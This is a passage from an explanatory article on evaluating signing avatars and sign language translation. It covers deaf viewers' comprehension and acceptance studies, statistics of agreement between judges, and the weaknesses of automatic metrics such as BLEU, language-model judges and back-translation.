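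In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, 30 deaf and hard of hearing signers assessed the translations, visual quality and naturalness of movement of Apple's photorealistic prototype. They could often understand the content but were less positive about the signing, particularly in comparison with real people. Working from the English, the prototype's language model had identified 97 percent of the non-manual features the sentences needed, and 91 percent of those it proposed were correct. But even when the system's plan correctly calls for raised eyebrows, a viewer may not see a convincing question.

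Misread questions can also distort these ratings. The human signer in the second Kazakh study was a novice, because the researchers thought a professional would make the comparison with the avatars unfair. The signer scored only 3.9 out of 5 for being humanlike. Imashev and Alizadeh suspect that some participants took the question about realism to mean whether the signer was a real interpreter.

Their third study also tracked where people looked. Viewers tended to watch the faces of the more natural signers, as deaf people do in conversation, and the hands of the least natural avatar. Eye tracking is useful here because it doesn't require translating a rating scale into sign language, but a viewer can look at an avatar's face and still misread its mouth.

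### Accepting an avatar

To measure acceptance, researchers ask people whether they would use an avatar, trust it, or want to see it in a particular place. The answers depend heavily on which avatar people have in mind.

In the Dutch study, 19 of the 22 participants (86 percent) thought that research on signing avatars should continue, but many of them also said that the technology was not ready for real use. The participants divided evenly on whether it could help in hospitals, the setting for which the researchers had built it, while 17 favored using it for travel information. The 86 percent figure therefore reflects support for developing avatars further, not acceptance of the stiff and sometimes scary one the participants had just watched.

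One version in the headset study let the German participants resize and move the avatar. Five of the nine said they would prefer to have these controls if they were easy to use, so they were also judging a hypothetical version. The controls they tried did not improve comprehension, and participants found the adjustable version significantly more stressful.

Taking part in a study can change people's opinions. In *Assessing the Deaf User Perspective on Sign Language Avatars* (2011), Kipp, Nguyen and colleagues held two focus groups in Germany with eight people in total, then surveyed 317 people online. Participants thought more highly of avatars afterwards than before. Perhaps they had learned what the technology could do, appreciated being asked, or were being kind to the researchers. Approval measured at the end of a study may therefore be higher than approval among people who simply come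 across an avatar, for example at a station.

People's views of signing avatars consistently depend on the use. In the American survey, participants thought avatars would be less helpful as interpreters in face-to-face meetings than on websites or in public places. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 18 of 24 participants accepted AI signing for low-stakes information, such as announcements in shopping malls and on public transport, but rejected it for medical instructions and personal communication.

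This distinction is sensible, but it does not show that the avatars are good enough for transport. The Chinese participants overestimated how much of the AI signing they had understood, and people who don't realize what they have failed to understand may accept too much. The German participants could repeat railway announcements only in fragments, yet such announcements are the kind of use that people in several countries regard as acceptable. Surveys of individual viewers also cannot show whether deaf organizations accept such a use.

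### Who is watching

Two studies of the same avatar could produce different scores because they recruited different viewers. In *Demographic and Experiential Factors Influencing Acceptance of Sign Language Animation by Deaf Users*, Kacorri, Huenerfauth and colleagues (2015) showed three avatars to 62 deaf users of American Sign Language and looked for characteristics that predicted their opinions and their answers to comprehension questions. Age, schooling and experience with technology helped predict the scores. According to a summary by Quandt and colleagues, people who knew and used more American Sign Language judged the avatars more harshly, as did those who had attended residential deaf schools, where signing is the main language.

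The larger American survey found something similar. People who had learned to sign later in life rated the human signer slightly harder to understand than early learners did, as expected, since late learners probably find fluent signing harder. But they rated the synthesized avatar easier to understand than early learners did. They probably expected less of the avatar or noticed fewer of its faults, since it would be surprising if they understood it better than people who had signed since childhood. Early learners may also rely on details of movement that the avatar lacked, which would have made it harder for them to understand. Asking participants what the signs meant could settle whether the groups differed in understanding, but asking how easy the signing was can't.

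An earlier EASIER study fits the idea that learners are more lenient. According to Imashev and Alizadeh, native and non-native signers in that study rated the avatar they preferred similarly but disagreed about the weaker one. Imashev and Alizadeh's own first study compared 12 deaf signers with six hearing interpreters, and the interpreters were more optimistic about using avatars for live translation. A panel of mostly hearing learners, who are often easier to recruit, could therefore make a mediocre avatar look better than it is.

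In the American survey, hearing participants rated ease of understanding 0.29 points higher than deaf participants, averaged over all three signers. The difference between the two avatars was 1.17 points. The choice of viewers is therefore unlikely to make a terrible avatar look excellent, but it could easily reverse the order of two nearly equal avatars, or make this year's version look better than last year's when only the panel has changed.

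### What to ask for before approving an avatar

Someone deciding whether to use an avatar should first consider what viewers will do with the information. A developer choosing between two ways of animating hands can learn a lot from naturalness ratings, which are quick to collect. But these ratings cannot show whether a viewer who has to catch a train will understand which platform to go to.

| Use | Measure to require | Detail that matters most |
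|---|---|---|
| Choosing an animation method | Ratings of naturalness and ease | The panel includes people who learned to sign early |
| A dictionary of single signs | Tested recognition | The test includes signs that differ only in mouthing |
| Station or airport announcements | Tested understanding of sentences | Viewers must get the time, place and platform right |
| Fixed medical phrases | Tested understanding of every phrase | Questions target the mistakes that could cause harm |
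| Live medical or legal conversation | Tested understanding of whole conversations | None of the studies described here tested this |

Filming a person is usually better for a small set of fixed phrases. The Dutch prototype included recorded videos of a deaf signer for some of its sentences, and viewers understood a human far better than the avatar. An avatar makes more sense when there are too many possible messages to film, but then nobody can test them all. The sentences chosen for testing should include questions, negatives, numbers, and descriptions of where things are, because these caused problems in several of the studies.

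A test of announcements should also resemble the conditions in which people will see them. Viewers should watch the avatar once, at normal speed, without first seeing a human sign the same message. Some viewers should watch a human signer instead, for comparison. The researchers should ask viewers what they would do next as passengers, because someone can remember the city and the type of train and still go to the wrong platform.

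Researchers should score the answers against the original written announcement. If they score them against the signs the avatar was supposed to produce, a system that signs the wrong platform clearly will get full marks. Asking people to retell announcements takes a lot of work. In the German study, each session took an hour and needed an interpreter. Multiple-choice pictures take less work, because a qualified judge can help write the questions once and any number of deaf viewers can then answer them, including those who do not read the written language well.

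Acceptance still matters, because people are entitled to refuse a system they understand perfectly well. But researchers should ask whether participants would accept a specific avatar in a specific setting, after telling them which messages they got wrong. A passenger who knows they would have missed their train can better judge whether to accept the avatar at a station.

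## When the few judges disagree

A railway company could hire the best judges available and still not find out whether its signing avatar is good. Suppose two fluent deaf translators watch the same announcement, and one gives it 80 out of 100 while the other gives it 45. One of them may have missed something, or they may come from different regions or have different ideas of what a score of 80 means. If the company had hundreds of judges, it could average their scores, but with only two it needs to know why they disagree.

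### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is the extent to which judges give the same item the same score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items rather than noise from the judges. Validity is whether the scores measure what people take them to measure.

Judges can agree without their scores being reliable. If two judges watch 50 excellent translations and rate every one "good", they agree perfectly, but so would two people who rate everything "good" without watching. Because the translations did not differ in quality, the scores had no differences to reflect, and they don't show whether these judges would notice a bad translation.

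Scores can also be reliable without being valid. In Lakhal and Bowden's British Sign Language study, even perfectly reliable realism scores would have ranked one avatar generator above another that signed more accurately.

### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

When judges sort items into categories, the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree. But they would agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa, which is meant for two judges who rate the same items, corrects for this:

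kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 avatar clips shows a question or a statement. Each answers "question" half the time, and they agree on 80 clips. If they had guessed at random, still answering "question" half the time, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For ordered categories, such as bad, moderate and good, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

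Fleiss's kappa extends the formula to three or more judges, who don't have to be the same people for every item. Observed agreement is the share of rating pairs that match for each item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. If 70 percent of ratings are "good" and 30 percent are "bad", chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58.

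For scores on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 100, the intraclass correlation is usually the better choice. It estimates reliability directly:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from noise)

Variance measures how spread out numbers are. If the judges give the same item similar scores and different items very different scores, the result is close to 1.

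Measured agreement also depends on whether a judge's strictness counts as disagreement. Suppose one judge gives three translations 80, 60 and 40, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20. Their rankings and the gaps between scores are the same, so the "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation is 1. The "absolute agreement" version is only 0.67, because the second judge always scores 20 points lower. Consistency is enough for choosing the better of two systems, provided the same judges rate both. A company that requires a score of at least 50 before it uses an avatar needs absolute agreement, because the middle translation would pass with the first judge and fail with the second.

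Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions and a simpler "one-way" version, then comparing them. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some judges are systematically stricter than others. When different judges rate different items, only the one-way version may be available. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a collection of recorded speech, used the one-way version for this reason.

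### How far judges have agreed

Some of the best-documented human ratings of sign language translation come from WMT-SLT, a competition at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. In 2022, seven teams submitted systems that translated Swiss German Sign Language into German. *Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT22)* (Müller, Ebling and colleagues, 2022) describes how four hearing interpreters watched each clip, read the translation and rated it by setting a slider between 0 and 100. Marks along the slider were numbered from 0, for nonsense, to 6, for perfect meaning and grammar.

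The interpreters rated some translations twice without being told that the repeats were a test of skill, and their kappas for agreement with themselves were 0.77, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.88. The organizers didn't publish a kappa for agreement between interpreters. They ranked the systems using different combinations of interpreters, and the order stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how closely the interpreters agreed on individual translations. WMT-SLT has published the raw scores, so someone could still calculate that agreement.

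For the next year's competition, *Findings of the Second WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT23)* (Müller, Alikhani and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.80 for agreement between three interpreters. When the same interpreter rated 134 translations twice, kappa was 0.79 or 0.80.

Jiang and colleagues used much the same procedure in the other direction, with deaf signers rating translations from text into three sign languages, and found much less agreement.

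| Study | Direction | Judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa for the same judge twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-SLT 2022 | Sign-to-text | 4 interpreters | Not published | 0.76 to 0.90 |
| WMT-SLT 2023 | Sign-to-text | 3 interpreters | 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Text-to-sign | 13 deaf signers | 0.36 | 0.49 |

These figures are weak evidence that interpreters are better judges than deaf signers, or that text is easier to judge than signing (though it may well be), because the WMT-SLT judges had a much easier job. They mostly had to tell nonsense from competent German. In 2023, the best system's average score was 0.7 out of 100, while the human translations averaged 84.

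A made-up example shows how much this can raise kappa. Four of the five sets of translations in 2023 came from machines. Suppose the judges put all of those in the lowest category, and that 70 percent of their ratings of the human translations were in the top category and 30 percent in the one below. The judges could then reach an overall kappa of 0.80 by agreeing on only 66 percent of the human translations, when chance alone would give 58 percent. Kappa for the human translations alone would be 0.20. The real scores were more spread out, but a kappa of 0.80 doesn't show that the judges could tell a good translation from a slightly flawed one.

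Jiang and colleagues' judges had more room to disagree, with the three systems averaging scores of 5, 22 and 30, and human signing shown in the same skeletal form averaging 77. The researchers also measured how similarly the judges ranked the translations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between judges was 0.77 across all the systems, but between 0.22 and 0.52 among translations from the same system.

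These judges largely agreed on which systems were better, but much less on which of a system's translations were better. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because translations that are nearly all terrible are hard to rank. The correlation of 0.22 was for a system like this, with an average score of 5. But a railway company needs to know whether particular announcements are good enough, and one judge's score is not a reliable way to tell.

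### Disagreeing with oneself

If a judge gives a translation 70 on Monday and 45 on Thursday, a colleague can't be expected to match both scores. How well judges agree with themselves puts a rough limit on how well they can agree with each other. The judges had a kappa of 0.36 with each other and only 0.49 with themselves, so much of the disagreement seems to come from unstable individual scores rather than a dispute about what good signing is.

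The gap between 0.49 and 0.36 suggests that the judges also differed in lasting ways, such as one being stricter than another. But the gap is small, and the figures are uncertain by about 0.09 and 0.05 respectively. The self-agreement figure also comes from only 50 to 100 translations per judge. In the 2023 competition there was no gap, so the interpreters differed from each other about as much as from themselves.

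High self-agreement does not prove good judgment. A judge may remember the earlier score, and a judge who always overlooks a missing headshake will overlook it both times.

These kappas also depend on how researchers calculated them. The judges used a scale from 0 to 100, but kappa needs categories, so both WMT-SLT and Jiang and colleagues divided the scale into seven bins. If the bins are equally wide, one runs from about 43 to 57, so scores of 44 and 56 count as agreement, while 42 and 44 count as disagreement. Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement the same, whether the scores are 42 and 44 or 0 and 100. If two judges' scores always differed by five points, they would fall in different bins about a third of the time.

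This matters little when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 100, as in the WMT-SLT competitions, but it can lower kappa a lot when many scores are in between. Müller and colleagues warn that kappa isn't well suited to continuous scales, and treat their figures as approximations. An intraclass correlation calculated from the original scores would avoid the problem.

### Agreeing on 98.7 percent of items

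A low kappa can also occur when judges hardly ever disagree. Das, Aishi and Kader (2026), in *IsharaBART*, describe a system that translates between Bangla sentences and glosses for Bangla Sign Language. To check their training data, they asked two signers to rate the fluency of 300 pairs of glosses and sentences as bad, moderate or good. The judges gave the same rating to 98.7 percent of the pairs, yet weighted kappa was only 0.495. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the ratings matched up:

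| | Second judge: good | Second judge: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge: good** | 294 | 0 |
| **First judge: moderate** | 4 | 2 |

The first judge rated 98 percent of the pairs "good" and the second 99.3 percent. Two people rating pairs "good" at random at those rates would agree on 97.4 percent of them. The judges' agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 2.6 percentage points. It exceeded chance by 1.3 points, about half of that maximum, which gives a kappa of 0.495.

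The kappa of 0.5 depends almost entirely on the two pairs that both judges rated "moderate". If the second judge had chosen two different pairs, the judges would still have agreed on 97.3 percent of the items, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. We can learn very little about the judges from a coefficient that two items can change this much.

Other coefficients give higher values. *Instrument to evaluate the perception of minimal contrasts in Chilean Sign Language* used Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when nearly all ratings fall into one category. For the Bangla ratings, AC1 would be 0.99. That fairly describes how often the judges agreed, but it can't show whether they would recognize a bad pair, because neither rated any pair "bad".

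The judges' scores for how well each pair preserved the meaning had the same problem. They averaged 99.2 out of 100, and the published intraclass correlation was 0.465. Das and colleagues see this as a sign of consistency. A value of 0.465 would be "fair" on the scale in *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus* but "poor" on the scale in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, though both papers credit their scales to the same guideline. These labels are conventions, so it is safer to look at the scores themselves. The 0.465 may also be a mistake, since the judges' published averages, spreads and correlation imply about 0.69.

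Das and colleagues also had the two signers rate 50 of the system's own translations in each direction. About three quarters of those ratings were "good", and the kappas were 0.364 and 0.443. These are only a little lower than 0.495, but the situation is very different. With so many "good" ratings, a kappa of 0.364 implies that the judges agreed on roughly 77 percent of the translations, if one ignores the distinction between bad and moderate. A test of judges therefore needs plenty of bad and mediocre translations. Even then, a study like this one can't show how well judges agree about signing, because they read glosses instead of watching video.

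### What more judges can do

If noise is the problem, averaging the scores of several judges helps, because one judge's lapses partly cancel out another's. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If *r* is the reliability of one judge's scores, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose one judge's reliability is 0.4. The formula gives 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.57, for two judges, 0.73 for four, and 0.82 for seven. Getting to 0.9 takes fourteen judges.

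Jiang and colleagues' panels for French, Italian and Swiss German Sign Language had two, four and seven judges. If every judge had rated every item, and one judge's reliability were 0.4, the French panel's average scores would still be nearly half noise. Their kappa of 0.36 can't go straight into the formula, because it comes from binned scores and isn't an estimate of reliability. The first few judges help most, so a second judge for French improves reliability much more than an eighth would for Swiss German. But fourteen judges is more than Jiang and colleagues hired for all three languages together.

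The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single judge from the reliability of an average, which is useful because researchers often publish only the latter. In *Neighborhood Density Effects in CSL Sign Recognition*, 29 deaf signers rated how often they used each of a set of signs in Chinese Sign Language. The intraclass correlation was 0.986 for the average of all 29. For a single signer, the formula gives about 0.71, even though the question was a fairly simple one about their own habits.

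Spearman-Brown assumes that the judges are equally good, that they are trying to measure the same thing, and that their mistakes are independent. If all seven judges learned from the same teacher that a certain regional sign is wrong, all seven will mark the avatar down for using it. Their average will be very reliable but unfairly low.

### Why judges disagree

Some disagreement is error. Judges get tired, look away or misread the text. In the 2023 competition, they took an average of 29 minutes to rate 100 translations, or about 17 seconds each. One judge commented that the large amount of nonsense could make it hard to keep concentrating. The material can also cause errors. Two of the three judges complained that some clips were badly cut, so the video and text didn't match. This may partly explain why the human translations of news broadcasts scored only 69, compared with 99 for those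 of example sentences from a dictionary. The news signing also came from live interpreters, who sometimes leave things out to keep up.

Judges from different regions can disagree without either being wrong. Das and colleagues note that signers of Bangla Sign Language sometimes sign the same word differently depending on where they live. If an avatar uses a sign that is common in the north but unknown in the south, a northern judge may find it clear while a southern judge finds it confusing. Written languages also vary by region. One of the Swiss judges objected to phrasing in the translations that sounded like German from Germany.

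Judges may also disagree because the criteria are unclear. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is a large part of the reason for their low kappas, since there is no accepted definition of a good translation into sign language. The WMT-SLT instructions for rating signed translations, for example, combine meaning and natural movement in one score. A 6 requires both to be perfect, and a 4 is for translations that keep most of the meaning, with movement that may look unnatural. The instructions don't cover an avatar that conveys the meaning perfectly but moves robotically. One judge might give it a 5 because passengers would understand it, while another gives it a 3 because people don't sign that way.

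The organizers of the 2022 competition wrote that they had removed all mention of grammar from the sign-to-text instructions so that judges would concentrate on meaning. But the published version mentions grammar at every level of the scale. A judge who followed the organizers' intention and a judge who followed the printed text could reasonably score the same translation differently.

Finally, judges who understand the criteria in the same way may still disagree about what good signing is. Müller and colleagues note that hearing interpreters' signing tends to follow the structure of the spoken language more closely than deaf signers' does. One deaf judge may find this style acceptable in a railway announcement, particularly if it stays close to the German on the display board, while another may consider it bad signing that a public company shouldn't be spreading. Neither has made a mistake,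 and their disagreement can't be resolved statistically.

Averaging reduces random error, but it can hide differences of region or opinion. Suppose six judges rate an announcement, and three northerners give it 90 while three southerners give it 10. The average is 50, the same as if all six had found it mediocre. Adding more judges from both regions would make the company more certain of the 50, although no passenger would find the announcement mediocre. If five of the six judges were northerners, the average would be 77, and the company might approve an announcement that southern passengers couldn't follow.

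Asking judges to rate some items again can help separate these causes. A judge who gives an announcement 10 the first time and 80 the second was probably careless one of those times. If three southern judges give it 10 both times, the company should ask them which sign they didn't understand.

### Training, clearer scales and discussion

Training works well when there is a right answer to learn. In a test described in *Reproducing American Sign Language sentences*, people watch a signed sentence and try to repeat it exactly, and native signers mark each attempt as correct or incorrect. Even native signers without a background in linguistics score it reliably after minimal training. They practice by scoring people who range from beginners to highly fluent signers, and learn which variations to accept. But deciding whether someone repeated a sentence is much easier than deciding whether an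 avatar translated one well. More generally, *L2/Ln Sign Language Tests and Assessment Procedures and Evaluation* reports that training raters to agree is a problem for many, if not most, sign language tests, and recommends periodic retraining.

Clearer scales should help judges who are weighing different things. The simplest improvement is to ask about meaning and movement separately. *SignGPT* did something similar by asking its raters two questions and telling them each covered a different aspect of the signing.

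*Development and validation of a fluency rating scale* (Haug, De Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in Zurich built a scale for fluency in Swiss German Sign Language. They interviewed sign language teachers, analyzed recordings of 28 signers and revised the scale after feedback from raters. The scale has six criteria, each with six levels. According to slides from HfH (2025), the college where several of the researchers work, the criteria include signing speed and repeated signs, and the team added self-corrections after the first version. Three deaf teachers, trained online by a deaf linguist, then used the scale to rate 162 short recordings.

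Measurements such as the number and length of pauses explained 88 percent of the variation in their scores, which is good evidence that the scale captures fluency. But an avatar can sign the wrong platform number without pausing, so a translation needs a separate score for meaning. Developing a scale for that would take similar work.

Besides giving a score, judges can mark individual errors and rate how serious each one is. If two judges both give an announcement 60, but one objects to the platform number and the other to the signer's eyebrow movements, their scores match only by coincidence. Marking errors reveals this and shows the developer what to fix. It takes judges more time, though, and doesn't guarantee closer agreement, since they may differ over whether something is an error.

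Discussion is the most natural way to resolve a disagreement, and sometimes the best. If one judge noticed a missing headshake and the other didn't, a short conversation will settle it. *Testing cycle*, a guide from the European Centre for Modern Languages, treats a difference between two scores as a reason to discuss how to apply the criteria.

But discussion can also make judges agree on mistakes. Suppose again that one judge's reliability is 0.4, so that seven independent judges would reach 0.82. Now suppose the judges discuss each translation before scoring it and tend to defer to the most experienced translator. If half of each judge's noise becomes a shared mistake, averaging can't remove that half, and the reliability of their average falls to 0.54. Yet their scores would look more reliable than before, because a shared mistake looks the same in the scores as a real difference between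 translations. Someone who applied Spearman-Brown to those scores would calculate a reliability of 0.94.

This risk is greater in a small language community, where the judges may be colleagues, or teacher and former student. Contradicting a respected translator in front of the others can strain these relationships, and a difference of a few points on a rating scale hardly seems worth that.

The judges can keep most of the benefit by discussing practice translations first and then scoring the real ones alone. If they discuss the real ones afterwards, the researchers should keep the original scores and use them to calculate agreement. Judges can then correct what they missed, and readers can see how many scores changed and toward which judge's view. When two judges still disagree and can explain why, the company should get both explanations along with the average. The announcement may be fine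 in the north but need a different sign in the south.

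## Automatic scores used in place of signers

At the pace Jiang and colleagues measured, their 13 deaf judges needed about 115 hours to rate 2,650 clips. A program can score the same clips more consistently and in a small fraction of that time. It is harder to establish whether an automatic metric is valid, meaning that its scores rise and fall with fluent people's judgments of the translations.

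### Counting shared words

A program calculates BLEU by finding what share of the words in the output also occur in the reference, then doing the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 100. Researchers often write "BLEU-4" because the longest runs it counts are four words.

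Suppose the reference is "The train to Hanover leaves from platform 4 at 13:20", and two systems translate a signed version of that announcement:

| Output | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Hanover leaves from platform 7 at 13:20 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 71 |
| At 13:20 the train to Hanover departs from platform 4 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 42 |

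The first output sends passengers to the wrong platform, and the second is correct. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces some of the effect of chance differences in wording, but a wrong digit still lowers the score very little.

Sign language makes this worse, because many of the words that BLEU counts have no separate sign. *Beyond BLEU* calculates that function words, such as "the" and "from", accounted for 37 percent of the BLEU points scored by six sign-to-text systems. In one German test set, prepositions and similar words occur 1,155 times in the written sentences and only 57 times in the glosses. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since signers express much of what prepositions mean through their use of space, which glosses leave out. Still, a system can supply many of these words from its knowledge of German alone.

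### High scores with the hands covered

That German test set belongs to Phoenix-2014T, a collection of television weather forecasts signed by nine interpreters, which researchers often use to compare systems. *Beyond BLEU* reran the six systems with parts of the video hidden. Three of them kept 80 to 83 percent of their BLEU scores when both hands were covered in every frame. The five systems trained without glosses still averaged 7.3 points when the hands and face were covered. On intact video, the best of the six systems scored only 2.5 points higher than the worst.

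The covers followed the outline of the hands, so some handshapes may have remained recognizable. Covering the hands with rectangles instead lowered the systems' scores by roughly another ten percent of the original values, but the pattern stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the visual input with random noise, every system's score fell to 1.2 points or below. The systems were therefore using some information from the video, though not necessarily the signing.

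Part of a high score may come from familiarity with the signers. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, tested three systems on people who did not appear in their training videos. On the weather forecasts, GFSLT-VLP fell from 21.44 BLEU-4 with familiar signers to 3.59 with unfamiliar ones, and SignCL fell from 22.74 to 3.66. GASLT scored lowest with familiar signers (15.74) but highest with unfamiliar ones (8.26), so someone who chose by the usual test would have picked the wrong system for the public.

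GFSLT-VLP was also one of the three systems that kept about 80 percent of their scores when the signers' hands were covered, which left it with roughly 18 points. On these figures, it scored higher on signers from its training data with their hands covered than on new signers in full view. The comparison is rough, because leaving out a signer also reduced the amount of training video, and one signer out of only nine can account for a lot of it.

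BLEU counted the words correctly in all of these tests, but flaws in the test sets let systems score well without translating well. In CSL-Daily, a collection of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language, several people sign the same sentence, so a system may be tested on a sentence it has already learned. In the German forecasts, 31 test sentences also occur word for word in the training data. Translations of these sentences averaged 52.5 BLEU points, compared with 21.4 for the rest.

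### Comparing meaning instead of words

A metric can avoid penalizing paraphrases by comparing what two sentences mean. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people rate translations between written languages. It takes a reference and an output and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model instructions, the reference and the output, and ask it for a similar score.

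Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, tested both kinds of metric on four systems that translate the German forecasts. They had a language model reword each system's output, then scored the reworded version. BLEU fell by more than half (for example, from 28.2 to 12.7 for the best system). BLEURT and the average score from four language models rose for every system.

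Rewording a translation does not recover anything the system missed in the signing, so an ideal metric would have given the same score. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that language models give higher scores to text that a language model wrote. In one example, the reference forecasts mostly cloudy weather in the north and northeast, with occasional light rain. The system wrote that rain would fall there and that it would otherwise be mostly dry. Putting this into smoother German raised one score from 65 to 85 out of 100, though the forecast was no more accurate. The researchers chose this example from the extreme cases. In most cases they looked at, rewording left the score unchanged or lowered it.

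The scores also depend on which language model gives them. One model gave the weakest system's translations an average of 38 out of 100, and another gave the same translations 75. A company that required a score of at least 50 would reject the system if it used the first model and approve it if it used the second. These were small models even for 2025, and a current one would probably judge the German better, but it would still compare two texts without watching the signer.

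Yazdani and colleagues also looked at hallucinations, which are fluent translations that do not match what the person signed. They had another language model sort the outputs by how badly they departed from the references, and used its labels as the standard for judging the metrics. Scores on all the metrics they compared fell as the departures became more severe. The researchers suspect that BLEURT and the language models are too lenient toward small errors in fluent sentences. That is plausible, but they could not find enough native signers to provide the human ratings needed to test it.

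Some researchers have tried to improve BLEU instead. In *Beyond a Single Reference*, Javorek, Železný and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five paraphrases of each reference, so that a correct translation in different words has more chances to match. Six people rated 70 translations from American Sign Language, and the average rating was only 1.45 out of 5. With the paraphrases, the rank correlation between BLEU and these ratings rose from 0.657 to 0.685. Among the 48 translations with particularly low or high BLEU scores, it rose from 0.578 to 0.659. More references ought to help, but with so few sentences, the rise across all 70 could easily be chance.

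### Asking questions about the translation

*Beyond BLEU* proposes a test more like the ones teachers use. A language model splits the reference into pieces of content, such as an action, a time, a place or a negation. It writes multiple-choice questions about each piece, each with one right answer, four wrong ones and the option "not stated". It throws out questions that it cannot answer from the reference, that it can answer without reading anything, or that have more than one right answer. Then it answers the remaining questions using only the system's translation, and the score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

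The question score works better than BLEU on written languages, for which human ratings already exist. Its average correlation with people's ratings of how close two sentences were in meaning was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for BLEU. The researchers also tested both scores on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, only some of which had the same meaning. When they compared one pair of each kind, the question score was higher for the true paraphrase 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for BLEU.

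But English pairs with different meanings scored 55.7 percent on average, because changing who did what to whom doesn't change the answers to most of the questions. A train announcement with the wrong platform might score 90 percent because only one of ten questions is about the platform. A railway company would do better to check the individual answers than the total, and to reject any announcement that fails the platform question.

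One person answered 50 of the questions from real system output, and the language model gave the same answer on 46. On the other four, the person chose "not stated" and the model picked an answer. One of these was the forecast that moved the snow line to about four hundred metres, which the model counted as correct. The metric therefore scores output slightly too high, at least by this one person's reading.

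On the weather forecasts, five of the six systems had question scores between 52.6 and 56.2 percent, too close to tell apart. The sixth, which had learned from glosses, scored 65.5 percent, although BLEU had ranked it second, a tenth of a point behind the leader. With the hands covered, the systems kept 64 to 80 percent of their question scores on the forecasts, but only 4 to 16 percent on the everyday Chinese sentences. Weather forecasts are repetitive, and interpreters often mouth words, so a system can apparently guess much of a forecast without seeing the hands.

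Every metric described so far treats the reference as correct. But when a forecast interpreter leaves out a detail, the German reference text still includes it. A system then loses points for translating the signing faithfully and gains points for guessing the missing detail.

### Measuring movement

The most direct metric for text-to-sign translation is the average distance between the avatar's pose and a human signer's across all points and frames. Because people sign at different speeds, many versions first use dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the two recordings in time to align them as closely as possible.

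To make this measurement, the programmer has to decide which points to include, whether to adjust for body size, whether to trim the still moments at the start and end, and what to do when the tracking software fails to detect a finger. Jiang and colleagues compared 48 combinations of these choices on a task that needs no judges. Given one recording of a sign in American Sign Language, the program had to find other recordings of the same sign among recordings of other signs. On a scale where 100 percent is perfect, an existing version of the metric scored 27 percent, and the best new one scored 55 percent.

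The best versions of pose distance used only the hands. They do not measure raised eyebrows or headshakes, so they would give the same score to a question and a statement with identical hand movements. All versions also penalize a good translation that puts the signs in a different order or uses another region's sign. They weight errors by their size in space, although one wrongly bent finger may matter more than an arm that swings too wide.

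A trained network that condenses each recording into a list of numbers can capture more than raw distance. One such network, SignCLIP, scored 91 percent on the retrieval task after extra training on American Sign Language. But SignCLIP represents a whole clip with one list, and Jiang and colleagues doubt that one list can hold the content of a sentence lasting more than ten seconds.

Another approach compares glosses. *SignBLEU* (2024) describes a version of BLEU that counts matches among labels for what the hands and other parts of the body are doing. To test it, two experienced signers performed 53 machine translations, and 18 evaluators rated the videos. The new metric tracked their ratings better than existing metrics did. Using human performers kept bad animation from affecting the ratings, but the test therefore covers only the choice of signs, not how well an avatar performs them.

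### Translating the signing back

*Progressive Transformers for End-to-End Sign Language Production* (2020) proposed back-translation as a way to evaluate generated signing. A model translates the signing back into text, which is usually scored with BLEU or a similar metric. The method is still common. *SignVerse-2M* (May 2026), which presents a collection of two million clips in more than 55 sign languages, used it as the main test of a signing generator.

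A back-translation score depends on how good the sign-to-text system is. *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production* (2026) used a system trained on a single collection of American Sign Language videos. On real human signing, the system scored about 2.5 BLEU and often produced stock phrases from instructional videos, unrelated to what the person had signed. The generated signing scored 1.24, but that score gives almost no information about the signing because the few matches came from common words.

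A better translator creates the opposite risk, because it may guess a missing word from context and so hide an error that would have confused a viewer. *SignGPT* calls its own automatic back-translation score a "noisy proxy" that mixes the system's errors with the evaluator's.

The same translator can also give a score without writing a translation. The researcher supplies the original sentence and measures the probability the model assigns to it given the signing, which is called the back-translation likelihood. This avoids errors the model would make in composing a sentence, but not any mistakes it makes in interpreting the signs.

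### Fourteen metrics and thirteen deaf judges

Jiang and colleagues compared 14 metrics with the average ratings of their deaf judges. The judges rated clips from two versions of a gloss-based system, one that fingerspelled words missing from its dictionary and one that skipped them. They also rated clips from a neural network that generated poses directly from text. The table gives rank correlations, where a negative number means the metric tended to rank clips higher when the judges liked them less.

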